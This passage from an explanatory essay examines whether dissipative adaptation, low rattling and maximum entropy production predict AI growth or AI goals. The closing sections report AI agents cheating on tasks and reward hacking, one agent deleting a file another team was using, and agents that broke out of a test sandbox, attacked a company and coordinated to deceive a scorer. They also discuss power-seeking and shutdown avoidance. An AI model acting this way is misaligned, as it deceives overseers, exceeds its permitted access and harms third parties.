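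The finished pattern blocked sound over a range of frequencies, and the edge of that range matched the 4-kilohertz tone. No single float has this property. The researchers could also predict how the floats would behave, which nobody can do for the beads in oil. So the drive had clearly shaped the structure. This doesn't show that the structure absorbed more energy, because a pattern can block sound by reflecting it.

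### Low rattling

In *Low rattling*, Chvykov, Berrueta, England and colleagues (2021) argue that a driven system spends most of its time in arrangements where the drive causes the least random motion. This rule does not involve absorbed energy. Similarly, sand grains on a vibrating metal plate bounce around where the plate shakes and collect along the lines where it is still.

To measure the rattling of an arrangement, one starts the system there, lets it run briefly, and records how far each coordinate moves, divided by the square root of the time. Let C be the table of variances and covariances of these movements. The rattling is then

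R = ½ ln(det C)

where det C is the determinant of the table. Its square root is proportional to the volume of nearby arrangements that the system wanders through in a short time, so R is the logarithm of that volume, up to a constant. The long-run probability of an arrangement q is approximately

P(q) ∝ exp(−γR(q))

where γ is a number close to 1 that depends on the system. If γ is exactly 1, an arrangement is half as likely if the system wanders through twice the volume.

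The effect is large when there are many coordinates. Three robots on a table have nine coordinates, because each has two for position and one for the direction it faces. Halving the random motion in all nine makes an arrangement 2⁹, or 512, times as likely.

A rule like this cannot be exact in general because, as in Landauer's blowtorch example, conditions elsewhere can affect how long a system spends in a state. Chvykov and colleagues accept this but argue that in a sufficiently messy system these distant influences mostly average out, so local motion is still a good guide. In a simulated random network of 1,000 states, the rate at which the system left each state was enough to predict roughly how much time it spent there. They could construct counterexamples, but only by careful tuning.

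They tested the rule on small robots called smarticles. Each has three links about 5 centimetres long, joined by two motors. The outer links, or arms, do not touch the table, so a robot cannot travel on its own, but a group can because the robots push and pull one another. The experimenters put three robots inside a ring and programmed all three to repeat the same arm movements every two seconds. Before each ten-minute run, the robots moved randomly for two minutes to scramble their positions.

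The robots spent most of their time in a few regular "dances", interrupted by occasional bursts of disorder. Just 0.1% of the accessible arrangements accounted for over 99% of the probability, so an arrangement in this group was, on average, about 99,000 times as likely as one outside it. With γ equal to 1, the rule would explain this ratio if random motion in each of the nine coordinates was about 3.6 times smaller in the favoured arrangements than in the others.

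Chvykov and colleagues also used the rule to make predictions in advance. They found two patterns of arm movement, A and B, that produced mostly different dances, and then switched between them at random. An arrangement has to be quiet under both patterns to last under the mixture, which leads to the formula

1/P(A+B) ∝ 1/P(A) + 1/P(B)

Suppose one dance has a probability of 0.2 under each pattern, and another has 0.2 under A but 0.001 under B. The sums on the right are 10 and 1,005, so the first dance should be about 100 times as likely under the mixture. The experiment confirmed the formula. The dances also gradually dissolved when the researchers added random arm movements, as the theory predicted.

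This supports dissipative adaptation more strongly than any of the earlier experiments does, because the researchers measured the quantity in their own formula and used it to predict new results. But the robots suit the theory well, because they move on a level surface, where every arrangement has the same energy. Chvykov and colleagues warn that the rule may fail where differences in energy matter as much as differences in rattling, as they could in many chemical systems. When they simulated 15 robots, the rule still described the probabilities, but only groups of three or four neighbours fell into regular motion, and only for several cycles at a time.

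### Why a quiet system may absorb less

According to the Institution of Mechanical Engineers, England describes rattling as what happens when matter turns incoming energy into random motion. A system can therefore have low rattling because it takes in little energy, or because it takes in a lot and moves in a regular way. Chvykov and colleagues define rattling so that large but orderly oscillations do not count.

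The following example, with invented numbers, has one coordinate and γ equal to 1.

| Arrangement | Power absorbed | Spread of random motion | Relative time spent there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumble | 4 W | 10 mm | 1 |
| Regular dance | 6 W | 1 mm | 10 |
| Near standstill | 1 W | 0.5 mm | 20 |

A system that starts as a jumble absorbs 4 watts. If the dance is the only other arrangement it can reach, its average absorption rises to 5.8 watts. If it can reach only the standstill, the average falls to 1.1 watts. If it can reach both, the average is 2.7 watts. Rattling falls in all three cases, but absorption rises only in the first.

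Low rattling thus makes sense of opposite results for energy absorption, such as the two outcomes in Kachman and colleagues' simulation. Chvykov and colleagues give the example of self-propelled particles that form crystals by pushing against one another until their forces balance. Each particle can keep using fuel while the crystal as a whole hardly moves.

The newer rule describes where a system spends its time in the long run. This is a different question from the one the two-outcome formula addresses, so the rule does not refute the formula. The rule requires only short measurements, whereas the formula requires the probabilities of the system running backwards. But the rule does not support the idea that driven matter tends to absorb more and more energy.

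### The origin of life

The 2017 simulations revived the argument over whether England had explained how life began. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer at Dartmouth College, thought they might show a first step toward life, in which matter that can harvest energy becomes ordered and tunes itself to its surroundings. He also wanted to see the result in an experiment, perhaps with glucose as the energy source.

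Sara Walker, a physicist at Arizona State University who studies the origin of life, told Quanta Magazine that England's account was "necessary but not sufficient". She pointed out that Jupiter's Great Red Spot has dissipated energy for at least 300 years, but that living things also gather information about their surroundings and act on it. A bacterium, for example, can swim towards food or away from poison. Walker wanted to see chemical networks that can "get up and walk away" from the environment in which they began. Kondepudi's trees and pellets do part of this, since they move towards conditions that sustain them. But they react directly to the forces on them, and the experiments don't show them storing information for later use.

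Jeremy Gunawardena, a mathematician and systems biologist at Harvard Medical School, emphasized heredity. He placed the origin of life at the point where structures reproduce and their properties affect how fast they do so, after which Darwinian evolution takes over. Nothing in the 25-chemical mixture had to copy itself or pass on a variation. Kondepudi, De Bari and Dixon see parallels to mutation and to selection by the environment in the nonliving systems their field studies, but they know of few that reproduce with inheritance.

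This gap is easy to overlook because "adaptation" can mean two things. Chemistry World's *Molecules react to their environment* distinguishes natural selection, which gradually fits replicators to a niche, from a chemical mixture's immediate response to new conditions. Horowitz and England's result concerns the immediate response, although the article suggests that their paper makes the two harder to distinguish.

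Eugene Shakhnovich, who supervised England as an undergraduate at Harvard, was much harsher than he had been in 2014. He said the simulations might be interesting as exercises in the physics of simple abstract systems, but he called any claim that they concern biology or the origin of life "pure and shameless speculations".

In his reply, England said he was not claiming that the work necessarily reveals where life as we know it came from, a question he called "a fraught mess" based on fragmentary evidence. He still suggested that physics might have given the first living or nearly living things some useful features "for free", which natural selection could then improve.

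That is a reasonable hypothesis, and far more modest than comparing the origin of life to rocks rolling downhill. To test it, researchers would need to check whether a realistic chemical mixture produces replicators, or parts that replicators need, more often with a drive than without one. They would also have to show that the absorbed work was responsible, since a drive can supply heat or raw materials that help for ordinary chemical reasons. Edelman notes in *On the evolutionary dynamics of complexity and consciousness* (2026) that some researchers have recently renewed the argument that growing biological complexity is "entropic", meaning consistent with the growth of entropy. But everything that obeys the second law, including the extinction of life, meets that condition.

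### Which systems absorb more

The simulations and the bead experiments show that some driven systems come to absorb more energy without natural selection. Others come to absorb less, and there is no general rule for predicting which a given system will do.

*Self-replication of a quantum artificial organism driven by single-photon pulses* (2021) extends dissipative adaptation to a quantum model in which work absorbed from light accompanies self-replication. *A Drive towards Thermodynamic Efficiency for Dissipative Structures in Chemical Reaction Networks* (2021), by contrast, describes a mechanism that favours efficiency. A structure that can maintain itself on a small chemical difference will survive a drop in supply that destroys one that needs a larger difference. If such structures feed on one another's leftovers, the supply weakens at each level, so the pressure to be efficient grows.

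High absorption can also have a biological cause. *Closed ecosystems extract energy through self-organized nutrient cycles* (Goyal et al., 2023) models communities of species that recycle nutrients, in which each species takes as much energy as it can for itself. Sufficiently diverse communities extracted close to the maximum possible energy, about 100 times as much as random collections of species. The model includes living competitors from the start, so ordinary ecology can account for the result.

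Researchers are still studying how order and dissipation affect each other. *Collective order reorganizes dissipation and powers an active engine* (2026) concerns active matter, whose particles each draw on a source of energy. Even when order changes how such a system dissipates energy, the total dissipated can rise, fall or stay the same.

If a system is messy enough, researchers could use the low-rattling rule to predict whether it will come to absorb more energy. They could start it in many different arrangements, run each one briefly, and measure its random motion and the power it absorbs. If the arrangements with the least random motion also absorbed the most power, they could predict that absorption would rise, then run the system for a long time to check. This is practical for three robots in a ring. For a mixture of chemicals on the early Earth, nobody knows which arrangements to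 include, and differences in energy between them might invalidate the rule anyway.

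## Does the physics predict the course of AI development?

Verdon's forecast that thermodynamics favours ever larger and smarter users of energy concerns far bigger systems than three robots in a ring. In December 2023 dr_s, a member of the online forum LessWrong, tested it in *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*. dr_s accepts England's derivation but doubts that it can predict much. In the post, dr_s draws an imaginary boundary around a tree, then the Earth, then the universe, and checks whether England's formula applies inside each boundary and gives any useful information.

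dr_s lists four things the formula requires: a system with internal parts that can change, measurable properties that many microscopic arrangements share, a heat bath, and a drive separate from the bath. A Petri dish that someone keeps warm and shakes regularly meets all four conditions. So does the Earth, with sunlight as the drive and cold space as the bath.

### A tree and bare soil

Suppose a square metre of bare soil absorbs 200 watts of sunlight, averaged over day and night, and turns it into heat at 290 K. The light comes from the Sun's surface, at about 5,800 K, so it brings a little entropy with it. The soil therefore produces entropy at a rate of

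200 × (1/290 − 1/5,800) = 0.66 W/K

If a tree covers the soil and absorbs the same 200 watts, its leaves turn most of the light into heat at once and store perhaps 2 watts as sugar. The tree burns much of that sugar itself, and fungi and bacteria consume the rest after it dies. Averaged over the tree's lifetime and decay, entropy production is again 0.66 W/K. It is about 1% lower while the tree is growing.

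A tree absorbs more sunlight than pale soil, but it may absorb less than dark soil, and a black plastic sheet would absorb more than most trees. So a tree's ability to dissipate sunlight cannot explain why it is there.

dr_s also suggests that England's formula favours a dead seed over a grown tree, because the seed's death looks easier to reverse. That is less convincing. Nobody can calculate either reverse probability, and a healthy seed in good soil usually grows. A gardener can predict this from the species, the soil and the weather without using the formula.

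### Why the Earth is not black

The Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it. A black planet in the same orbit would reflect none and produce more entropy. The figures below assume that sunlight delivers a global average of 340 watts per square metre and that the planet radiates as much energy as it absorbs.

| Planet | Sunlight reflected | Sunlight absorbed (W per m²) | Temperature at which it radiates (K) | Entropy production (W/K per m²) |
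|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice-covered Earth | 60% | 136 | 221 | 0.6 |
| Earth today | 30% | 238 | 255 | 0.9 |
| Black planet | 0% | 340 | 278 | 1.2 |

(Radiation carries a third more entropy than dividing energy by temperature suggests. Including this would raise all three rates by a third without changing the comparison.)

After more than four billion years, the Earth's clouds, snow and deserts still reflect a lot of sunlight, and more than 600 million years ago the planet seems to have spent tens of millions of years largely covered in ice. Both facts would be surprising if the Earth tended strongly towards the highest total entropy production, because a darker planet would absorb more sunlight and produce more entropy.

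As a defender of MEP can point out, the Earth's materials limit its colour, since water forms white clouds and white ice. But this means one has to learn the planet's reflectivity from meteorology before applying the principle. Paltridge's successful calculation does not help the defender here, because it left out the absorption of sunlight.

dr_s also mentions Mercury, which receives about as much sunlight in total as the Earth does, although it is much smaller. It is dark and close to the Sun, so each square metre produces roughly five times as much entropy as a square metre of the Earth. It has no life. This does not refute MEP, which compares outcomes under the same constraints, but it does show that a planet can dissipate a great deal of energy without anything living or intelligent on it.

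### A universe without a drive

The universe as a whole fails England's fourth condition because, as far as anyone knows, nothing outside it does work on it. It may have something like a heat bath, because physicists assign a very low temperature to the cosmic event horizon, the boundary beyond which events happening now can never affect us. But without a drive, England's work term disappears and only the ordinary approach to equilibrium remains.

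Stars drive processes on planets, so parts of the universe can still meet the conditions. But Verdon claims that the universe as a whole is biased towards certain futures. To support that, he would have to show that what happens in these parts determines the future of the whole, but most of the universe's entropy is outside them.

Egan and Lineweaver (2009), in *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe*, added up the entropy of everything in the observable universe:

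| Component | Entropy, in units of k |
|---|---|
| Supermassive black holes | 3 × 10¹⁰⁴ |
| Black holes left by stars | 6 × 10⁹⁷ |
| Cosmic microwave background | 5 × 10⁸⁹ |
| Gas between stars and galaxies | 7 × 10⁸¹ |
| Stars | 1 × 10⁸¹ |

The cosmic microwave background is faint radiation left over from the early universe. Planets and living things have too little entropy to appear in the table. Egan and Lineweaver count the cosmic event horizon separately. Its entropy is about 2.6 × 10¹²² k, far more than that of everything in the table combined.

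Black holes dominate because of how their entropy depends on mass:

S = 4πkGM² / (ħc)

Here M is the mass, G is the gravitational constant, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. Doubling the mass of a black hole quadruples its entropy, whereas doubling the amount of ordinary gas at the same temperature and density only doubles the gas's entropy. A black hole as heavy as the Sun has an entropy of about 10⁷⁷ k, several billion billion times the Sun's. An outside observer can learn only a black hole's mass, spin and charge, and the formula implies that an enormous number of microscopic arrangements share the same three values.

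*A New Census of the Universe's Entropy* (Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues, 2024) gives a much lower total for supermassive black holes, about 9 × 10¹⁰¹ k, which is still more than a trillion times the entropy of the microwave background.

Some physicists leave black holes out of such totals. *On the nature of cosmological time* (2015) gives three possible reasons. One might reject the formula for black hole entropy, hold that entropy behind a horizon has no effect outside it, or redefine the paper's hypothesis linking cosmological time to entropy so that it counts only the entropy of radiation. Redefining the hypothesis would not change how much entropy black holes have, and the formula has strong theoretical support. Observations of gravitational waves also support a closely related prediction, that the total area of the horizons grows when black holes merge. *GW250114* (2025) reports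 that the black hole left by one merger almost certainly has a larger horizon area than the original two combined. If black holes were left out, the microwave background would contribute the most entropy, and like black holes, it was not made by any civilisation.

### Two black holes against a galaxy

In a discussion under the post, dr_s imagines a civilisation that uses all the starlight in the Milky Way and radiates it away at the temperature of the microwave background. It then steers apart two black holes that would have merged and endangered an inhabited system. dr_s estimates that preventing the merger cancels more than three trillion years of the civilisation's entropy production. A recalculation gives a smaller figure, based on these inputs:

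- Each black hole has three times the Sun's mass. In units of the entropy of a one-solar-mass black hole, each has 3² = 9, or 18 for the pair. A merged hole of six solar masses has 6² = 36. The merger therefore adds 18 units, or 1.9 × 10⁷⁸ k, which is 2.6 × 10⁵⁵ joules per kelvin.
- The galaxy's starlight amounts to about 10³⁷ watts, a round figure equal to the output of some 26 billion Suns. Radiated at 2.7 K, it produces entropy at 3.7 × 10³⁶ W/K.

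Dividing the first result by the second gives 7 × 10¹⁸ seconds, or roughly 200 billion years. In a real merger, gravitational waves would carry away some of the mass and the new black hole would spin. These effects could nearly halve the time, but it would still be many times the age of the universe.

So even with the correction, a civilisation could grow, spread and protect its members, yet leave the universe with less entropy than if it had never existed. If physics favoured the future with the most entropy, it would favour dropping matter into black holes. Dropping a kilogram of anything into a black hole of three solar masses adds about 4 × 10²⁴ joules per kelvin of entropy. Turning the same kilogram entirely into heat at 300 K, which no known technology can do, would add 3 × 10¹⁴.

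A defender can reply that most matter has no easy way into a black hole. The Earth will keep orbiting the Sun instead of falling into anything. But then what happens depends on the available paths, and one has to study them to find out whether any lead to an intelligent civilisation.

### AI's share of the sunlight

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, more than two million times as much. The electricity figure covers all kinds of data centre, so AI's share is smaller.

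Laying black sheeting over a square of pale desert about 25 kilometres on a side would produce the same heat. This assumes that the desert receives an average of 250 watts of sunlight per square metre, and that sand reflects 40% of it and the sheeting 5%. Without doing any computing, the sheeting would raise the Earth's entropy production about as much as all the world's data centres do.

How much a data centre adds to the Earth's dissipation also depends on the source of its electricity. Solar power adds little unless the panels are darker than the ground beneath them, because the sunlight that reaches them would mostly have become heat anyway. As dr_s points out, burning fossil fuel releases energy that living things captured from sunlight millions of years ago. Nuclear reactors make a clearer difference, because they release energy that would mostly have stayed in the uranium.

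The IEA expects data centres' electricity use to roughly double by 2030. Its report projects 950 TWh, and its later World Energy Outlook projects about 1,000 TWh, according to Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. Using 1,000 TWh in a year would mean an average of 114 GW, or about one millionth of the sunlight Earth absorbs.

### What the energy forecast depends on

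IEA analysts base their projection on how many people use AI, what they use it for, how much electricity each use takes and what could hold construction back. A set of IEA slides, *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), lists the main bottlenecks as grid connections, new transmission lines, transformers, gas turbines, memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins chips and memory into one unit. The IEA expects the shortage of fast memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. More than 2,500 GW of projects worldwide, including wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, are waiting for grid connections, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*.

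Suppose that by 2030 electricity grids could supply another 60 GW of data centres, but memory manufacturers could equip only 40 GW. An engineer would conclude that the industry can add at most 40 GW. Someone using MEP would need the same two figures to find that limit, and would then predict that the industry reaches it.

That prediction could fail, because companies also need money and customers. The IEA says that data-centre growth will depend on financial markets and the returns investors expect. If investors paid for only 30 GW, the MEP forecast would be wrong, unless a defender counted the investors' caution as another constraint.

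The ordinary forecasting method has had at least one success. The IEA reports that data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, in line with its projections. To show that MEP adds something, its supporters would have to publish a forecast that differed from the IEA's and proved more accurate.

They would also have to explain why AI should increase energy use overall. The IEA estimates that economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4%. But it also estimates that known uses of AI, such as running factories more efficiently, could save more than 13 exajoules (about 3,600 TWh) by then. That is about 3% of the energy that consumers use, and several times what data centres may use in 2030. The savings depend on companies adopting these methods, and cheaper energy might encourage people to use more. AI could therefore raise or lower total energy use, and neither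 MEP nor dissipative adaptation predicts which.

### Local growth and long times

A defender of Verdon's forecast can accept that AI's share is tiny today. Life also started small, and exponential growth can close a huge gap. If data centres' electricity use kept growing at the rate projected for 2025 to 2030, about 16% a year, by 2130 it would equal all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. On this view, growth happens wherever there is energy to use, and over long periods the systems that capture the most energy outcompete the rest.

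Han and colleagues see this kind of competition in their silver chains, where the first to form usually left too little voltage for another. They suggest that natural selection may be one case of a more general physical selection. Data centres compete in a similar way, since one that secures a grid connection may leave less capacity for the next.

The company that wins a competition for power need not be the one that dissipates most. Two companies might want the same 100-megawatt connection, and either would use all of it. The winner may have applied earlier or offered more money, but the entropy produced would be the same whichever company got it. Once connected, a company that gets more useful work from its 100 megawatts can charge less or earn more, so efficiency gives it a competitive advantage.

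The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. AI-focused data centres still used 50% more electricity in 2025, partly because people now use AI for video, long reasoning and work by agents. These uses can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text reply. If every task had been of the same kind, a tenfold gain in efficiency and a 50% rise in electricity use would have meant 15 times as many tasks.

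Verdon could fairly cite this as a case of efficiency and energy use rising together, but energy use rose only because demand grew faster than efficiency. Lotka thought that organisms that use energy more efficiently have the advantage when energy is scarce, and companies waiting years for a grid connection are in a similar position. Ueltzhöffer (2020), in *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation*, also describes a pressure towards efficiency alongside the one that favours dissipative structures. Forecasters have to determine which pressure is stronger in each case.

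People can also limit AI development on purpose. dr_s argues that if people have a real choice about growth, the thermodynamic preference cannot be very strong, since someone who falls from an aeroplane cannot choose whether to obey gravity. But a statistical tendency can persist despite individual choices. For example, if one town refuses a data centre, the company may build it in another.

A limit that covered the whole industry would be a better test. Such a limit is at least feasible. The IEA notes that some parts of the supply chain depend on a small number of producers, and governments can regulate a few large suppliers more easily than thousands of customers. Countries have given up energy sources before, as Germany did in 2023 when it closed its last nuclear power stations, which still worked. Whether governments will limit AI depends on how they judge its risks and benefits and on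 whether they trust one another to keep an agreement, and neither theory covers those questions.

Long times do not necessarily favour the fastest growth either. Imagine two civilisations, with invented numbers. One increases its energy use by 1.5% a year but has a 1% chance each year of destroying itself. The other grows by 1% a year with a 0.1% chance. After 500 years:

| | Faster civilisation | Slower civilisation |
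|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving | 0.7% | 61% |
| Energy use if it survives, compared with the start | 1,700 times | 145 times |
| Average energy use, counting collapse as zero | 11 times | 88 times |

The slower civilisation is far more likely to survive, so it uses more energy on average. If the difference in risk were smaller, the faster one could use more. dr_s makes a related point about life in general. If a system can easily fall into a dead state and almost never gets out, the energy it would have dissipated while alive does not bring it back. Han and colleagues' principle also requires that a structure not destroy itself with its own heat. Much of the disagreement about AI is over how large such risks are, so a forecast that assumes survival leaves out much of what is in dispute.

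### The least a computation can cost

Thermodynamics does put firm limits on computing. The best known comes from Rolf Landauer, who also devised the blowtorch argument. In 1961 he argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

kT ln 2

of heat, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K. Before the erasure, the bit may be a 0 or a 1. Afterwards it is always 0, so its entropy has fallen by k ln 2. By the second law, the surroundings must gain at least that much, and at temperature T this requires kT ln 2 of heat.

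At this limit, the 55 GW that data centres used in 2025 would be enough to erase about 2 × 10³¹ bits every second. Real computers use far more energy than the limit requires. A chip that uses 1,000 watts to do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, roughly the performance of AI chips in the early 2020s, uses 10⁻¹² joules for each calculation. At Landauer's limit, that would be enough to erase about 350 million bits, far more than one calculation needs to erase. The limit therefore leaves engineers a lot of room to improve efficiency.

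The limit is lower at lower temperatures, so erasing a bit at 2.7 K could take about a hundredth as much energy as at 300 K. On Earth, though, a refrigerator would have to pump the heat back up to room temperature, and even a perfect one would use all the energy saved. In principle, a computer can also avoid the limit by never erasing anything and running its steps backwards once it has the answer.

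Susanne Still, David Sivak and colleagues, in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, derived a related limit for any system that responds to a changing signal. The system's state holds some information about the signal so far, but only part of this helps to predict what comes next. Each time the signal changes, the system wastes an average amount of work equal to

kT × (information about the present signal − information about the next signal)

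with one bit counting as ln 2. If a system's state holds 3 bits about the present signal and only 2 bits about the next, it wastes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K. A system that stored only the 2 useful bits would not have to waste any work at this step.

In this one respect, better prediction lets a system dissipate less, which is the opposite of what one might expect if intelligence existed to produce entropy. The savings are far too small to affect a data centre's electricity bill. An AI company that wants better predictions may train a larger model and use much more power, which is consistent with the formula.

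A forecaster can use limits like these to reject a plan for a computer that erases bits using less than kT ln 2 of energy per bit, or to calculate the minimum energy that a given amount of erasure will need. Predicting how much computing people will want, and how close their machines will come to the limit, requires economics, engineering and politics.

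## Does the physics predict the goals of advanced AI?

A computer that draws 1,000 watts in a room at 300 K produces entropy at 3.3 W/K. Suppose it is running a chess program whose goal is to win. If a programmer flips one sign in the code so that the program ranks the worst moves highest, its goal becomes losing, but the chips do about the same number of calculations. The room warms up just as fast either way, so nobody could tell from the heat which program is running.

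Maximum entropy production (MEP) is a claim about the heat a system produces, so it can't be used to distinguish between two programs that produce the same heat but have different goals. Dissipative adaptation looks more promising because it concerns a system's history, and AI systems acquire their aims through training. But identical networks can end up with different aims after similar training.

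### One network, three loyalties

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, did this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. They trained one copy to please the user, another to please the automated grader that scores a model's answers, and a third to please OpenAI's leadership.

They then trained the copies further on invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one way of writing a Python loop and a rival party preferred another. A second set swapped the preferences. On short programming tasks, each copy leaned towards the style preferred by the party it had learned to please. All three models have the same number of parameters, so they do about the same arithmetic and release about the same heat for each word they produce.

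Commercial models also behave very differently from one another. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The estimates are rough (for Claude Opus 5.5 the range is 1.2% to 7.8%), but a gap of 62 points is far too large to be noise.

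A cheating rate describes behaviour, which is only indirect evidence of a goal. The models also differ in size and design, so the tracker alone is not enough to identify the cause of the gap. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) makes a closer comparison between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its output scores well. V3 cheated in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%.

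Thaman attributes the difference to this later stage of training, but this is only one pair of models, and they differ in more than the use of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero probably also uses more electricity per task, because it writes out long chains of reasoning, and someone could cite that as a thermodynamic cause. But across all 13 models in the study, protecting the grading files and checking each step cut the average cheating rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without any change to the models.

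Other researchers also focus on training. Højmark and colleagues tested successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training, and the later versions sided with the grader more often. NIST, the US standards agency, advises developers to design training tasks carefully so that models do not learn to exploit loopholes. Training can also reduce bad behavior. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude trained other models to score better on tests of ten kinds of failure, such as deception, without making them less capable. To predict whether a new model will cheat, an outsider should ask what its developers rewarded and how well they checked the results, since its power consumption would not help.

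### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a more direct link between entropy and purpose. They considered all the paths a system could follow from its present state X over the next stretch of time τ, and defined the causal entropy of that state as

S(X, τ) = −k Σ P(path | X) ln P(path | X)

where the sum runs over the paths. The entropy is large when many different futures are about equally likely. They then proposed a force that pushes the system towards states with more open futures:

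F = T_c × (gradient of S)

The gradient points in the direction in which S rises fastest, and T_c is a constant that sets the strength of the force.

A walker in a corridor of five cells shows the effect. At each step it must move one cell left or right, except at the ends, where only one move is possible.

| Starting cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible paths of four steps | 6 | 9 | 12 | 9 | 6 |

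If all the paths from a cell are equally likely, S is k times the logarithm of the number of paths. S is therefore highest in the middle, and the force pushes the walker there.

Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* describes simulations in which a particle in a box moved to the centre, and a pendulum on a sliding pivot swung up and balanced upside down. In a model of tool use, one disc used a second to knock a third out of a tube too narrow for the first to enter. In a model of cooperation, two discs together brought another within reach.

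Wissner-Gross concluded that intelligent behaviour comes from trying to keep one's future freedom of action. Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* presents the idea as an explanation of how a superintelligence might come to dominate the world. If the force were a law of nature, physics would predict that every sufficiently intelligent system, including AI, would try to keep its options open.

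But the simulations included the force only because Wissner-Gross and Freer added it. A real particle wanders all over its box, and a real pendulum hangs down. To calculate the force, a computer has to survey many possible futures from each nearby state. Engineers can program a machine to do this, but there is no known way for a gas molecule to do it. The simulations show that a planner programmed to keep many options open can look purposeful, which is interesting for robotics but tells us little about matter in general.

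The force depends on how many futures are possible, not on how quickly entropy is produced, although Gizmodo calls the idea a "Maximum Causal Entropy Production Principle". For example, a particle can sit in the middle of a box without dissipating anything.

Kappen (2013) showed in *Comment* that the force vanishes whenever time runs in steps and the random noise is the same in every state. Suppose, for example, that the walker tosses a coin at every step and stays put when the toss would move it into a wall. There are then 16 equally likely four-step paths from every cell, so S is the same everywhere and there is no force. If time is continuous, the causal entropy depends on a function that Wissner-Gross and Freer did not specify. So whether the walker moves toward the middle of the corridor depends on how the modeller describes its randomness.

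The principle can also be read more modestly, as a statement about an observer's knowledge. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) treats it as an assumption of maximum ignorance about which of the available paths an agent will take. This resembles Dewar's defence of MEP as a method of inference, and it has the same weakness, because the assumption might be wrong for a given agent. The science writer Philip Ball, in *Stuck in the middle again* (2013), found the original paper interesting and "quite soberly presented". He thought its critics, Gary Marcus and Ernie Davis, were mainly attacking the larger claims Wissner-Gross had made when promoting his startup, Entropica.

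A developer could reward an AI system for keeping its options open, but then the developer would have supplied the goal. A more worrying possibility is that a system keeps its options open without being rewarded for it, because doing so helps it achieve its other goals.

### Why many goals make resources useful

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources and protect themselves, unless their designers prevented it. A system built to play chess, for example, would play better with more computers and could not play at all if someone switched it off.

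Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), called this instrumental convergence. He combined it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. On his view, which doesn't rely on any law about entropy, we can predict some of what a very capable AI system would do to reach its goal without knowing what the goal is.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple case, an agent can either shut down or continue to a junction that leads to three other outcomes. If all four outcomes have random values drawn in the same way, each is equally likely to be the best, so an agent that always chooses the best will avoid shutdown three times out of four. If 99 outcomes lie beyond the junction, it will avoid shutdown 99% of the time.

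The theorem assumes a perfect planner and goals that are random in this even-handed way, and training produces neither. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to make the assumption about goals more realistic by considering only those that fit the rewards an agent received in training. They found that, under simplifying assumptions, the agent would still be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

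The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is less convinced. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he finds that even random desires favour choices that leave more options for later, leave less to chance or keep the agent's desires from changing. He finds no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to Bostrom's warning of catastrophe.

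Whether an AI system would seek more energy depends largely on its goal. A power station is of little use to a system that only aims to answer one question and then stop, but a system that aims to prove as many theorems as possible over the next century might seek several, if their benefit to that goal outweighed the effort of getting them.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke out of their offline environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The behavior fits Omohundro's argument well, because the agents had a score to raise and outside access could help them raise it.

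### Which AI systems spread

Dan Hendrycks makes a different argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), one that does not require AI systems to plan. Natural selection needs only variation, a way for traits to pass from one generation to the next, and differences in how well the variants spread. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet these conditions, and that competition between companies and between armies will favour systems that deceive people and gain power.

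Even small differences in growth rate add up. If two versions of an AI system start out equally common and the number of copies of the first grows 10% faster each month, the first will outnumber the second by about ten to one after two years. It might spread faster because it does better work, because it costs less to run, or because users grow attached to it and won't give it up.

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that this process may resemble dog breeding more than evolution in the wild, because people choose which AI systems to copy and can choose obedient ones. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much control people will keep. Published safety scores like Gray Swan's should help buyers choose well.

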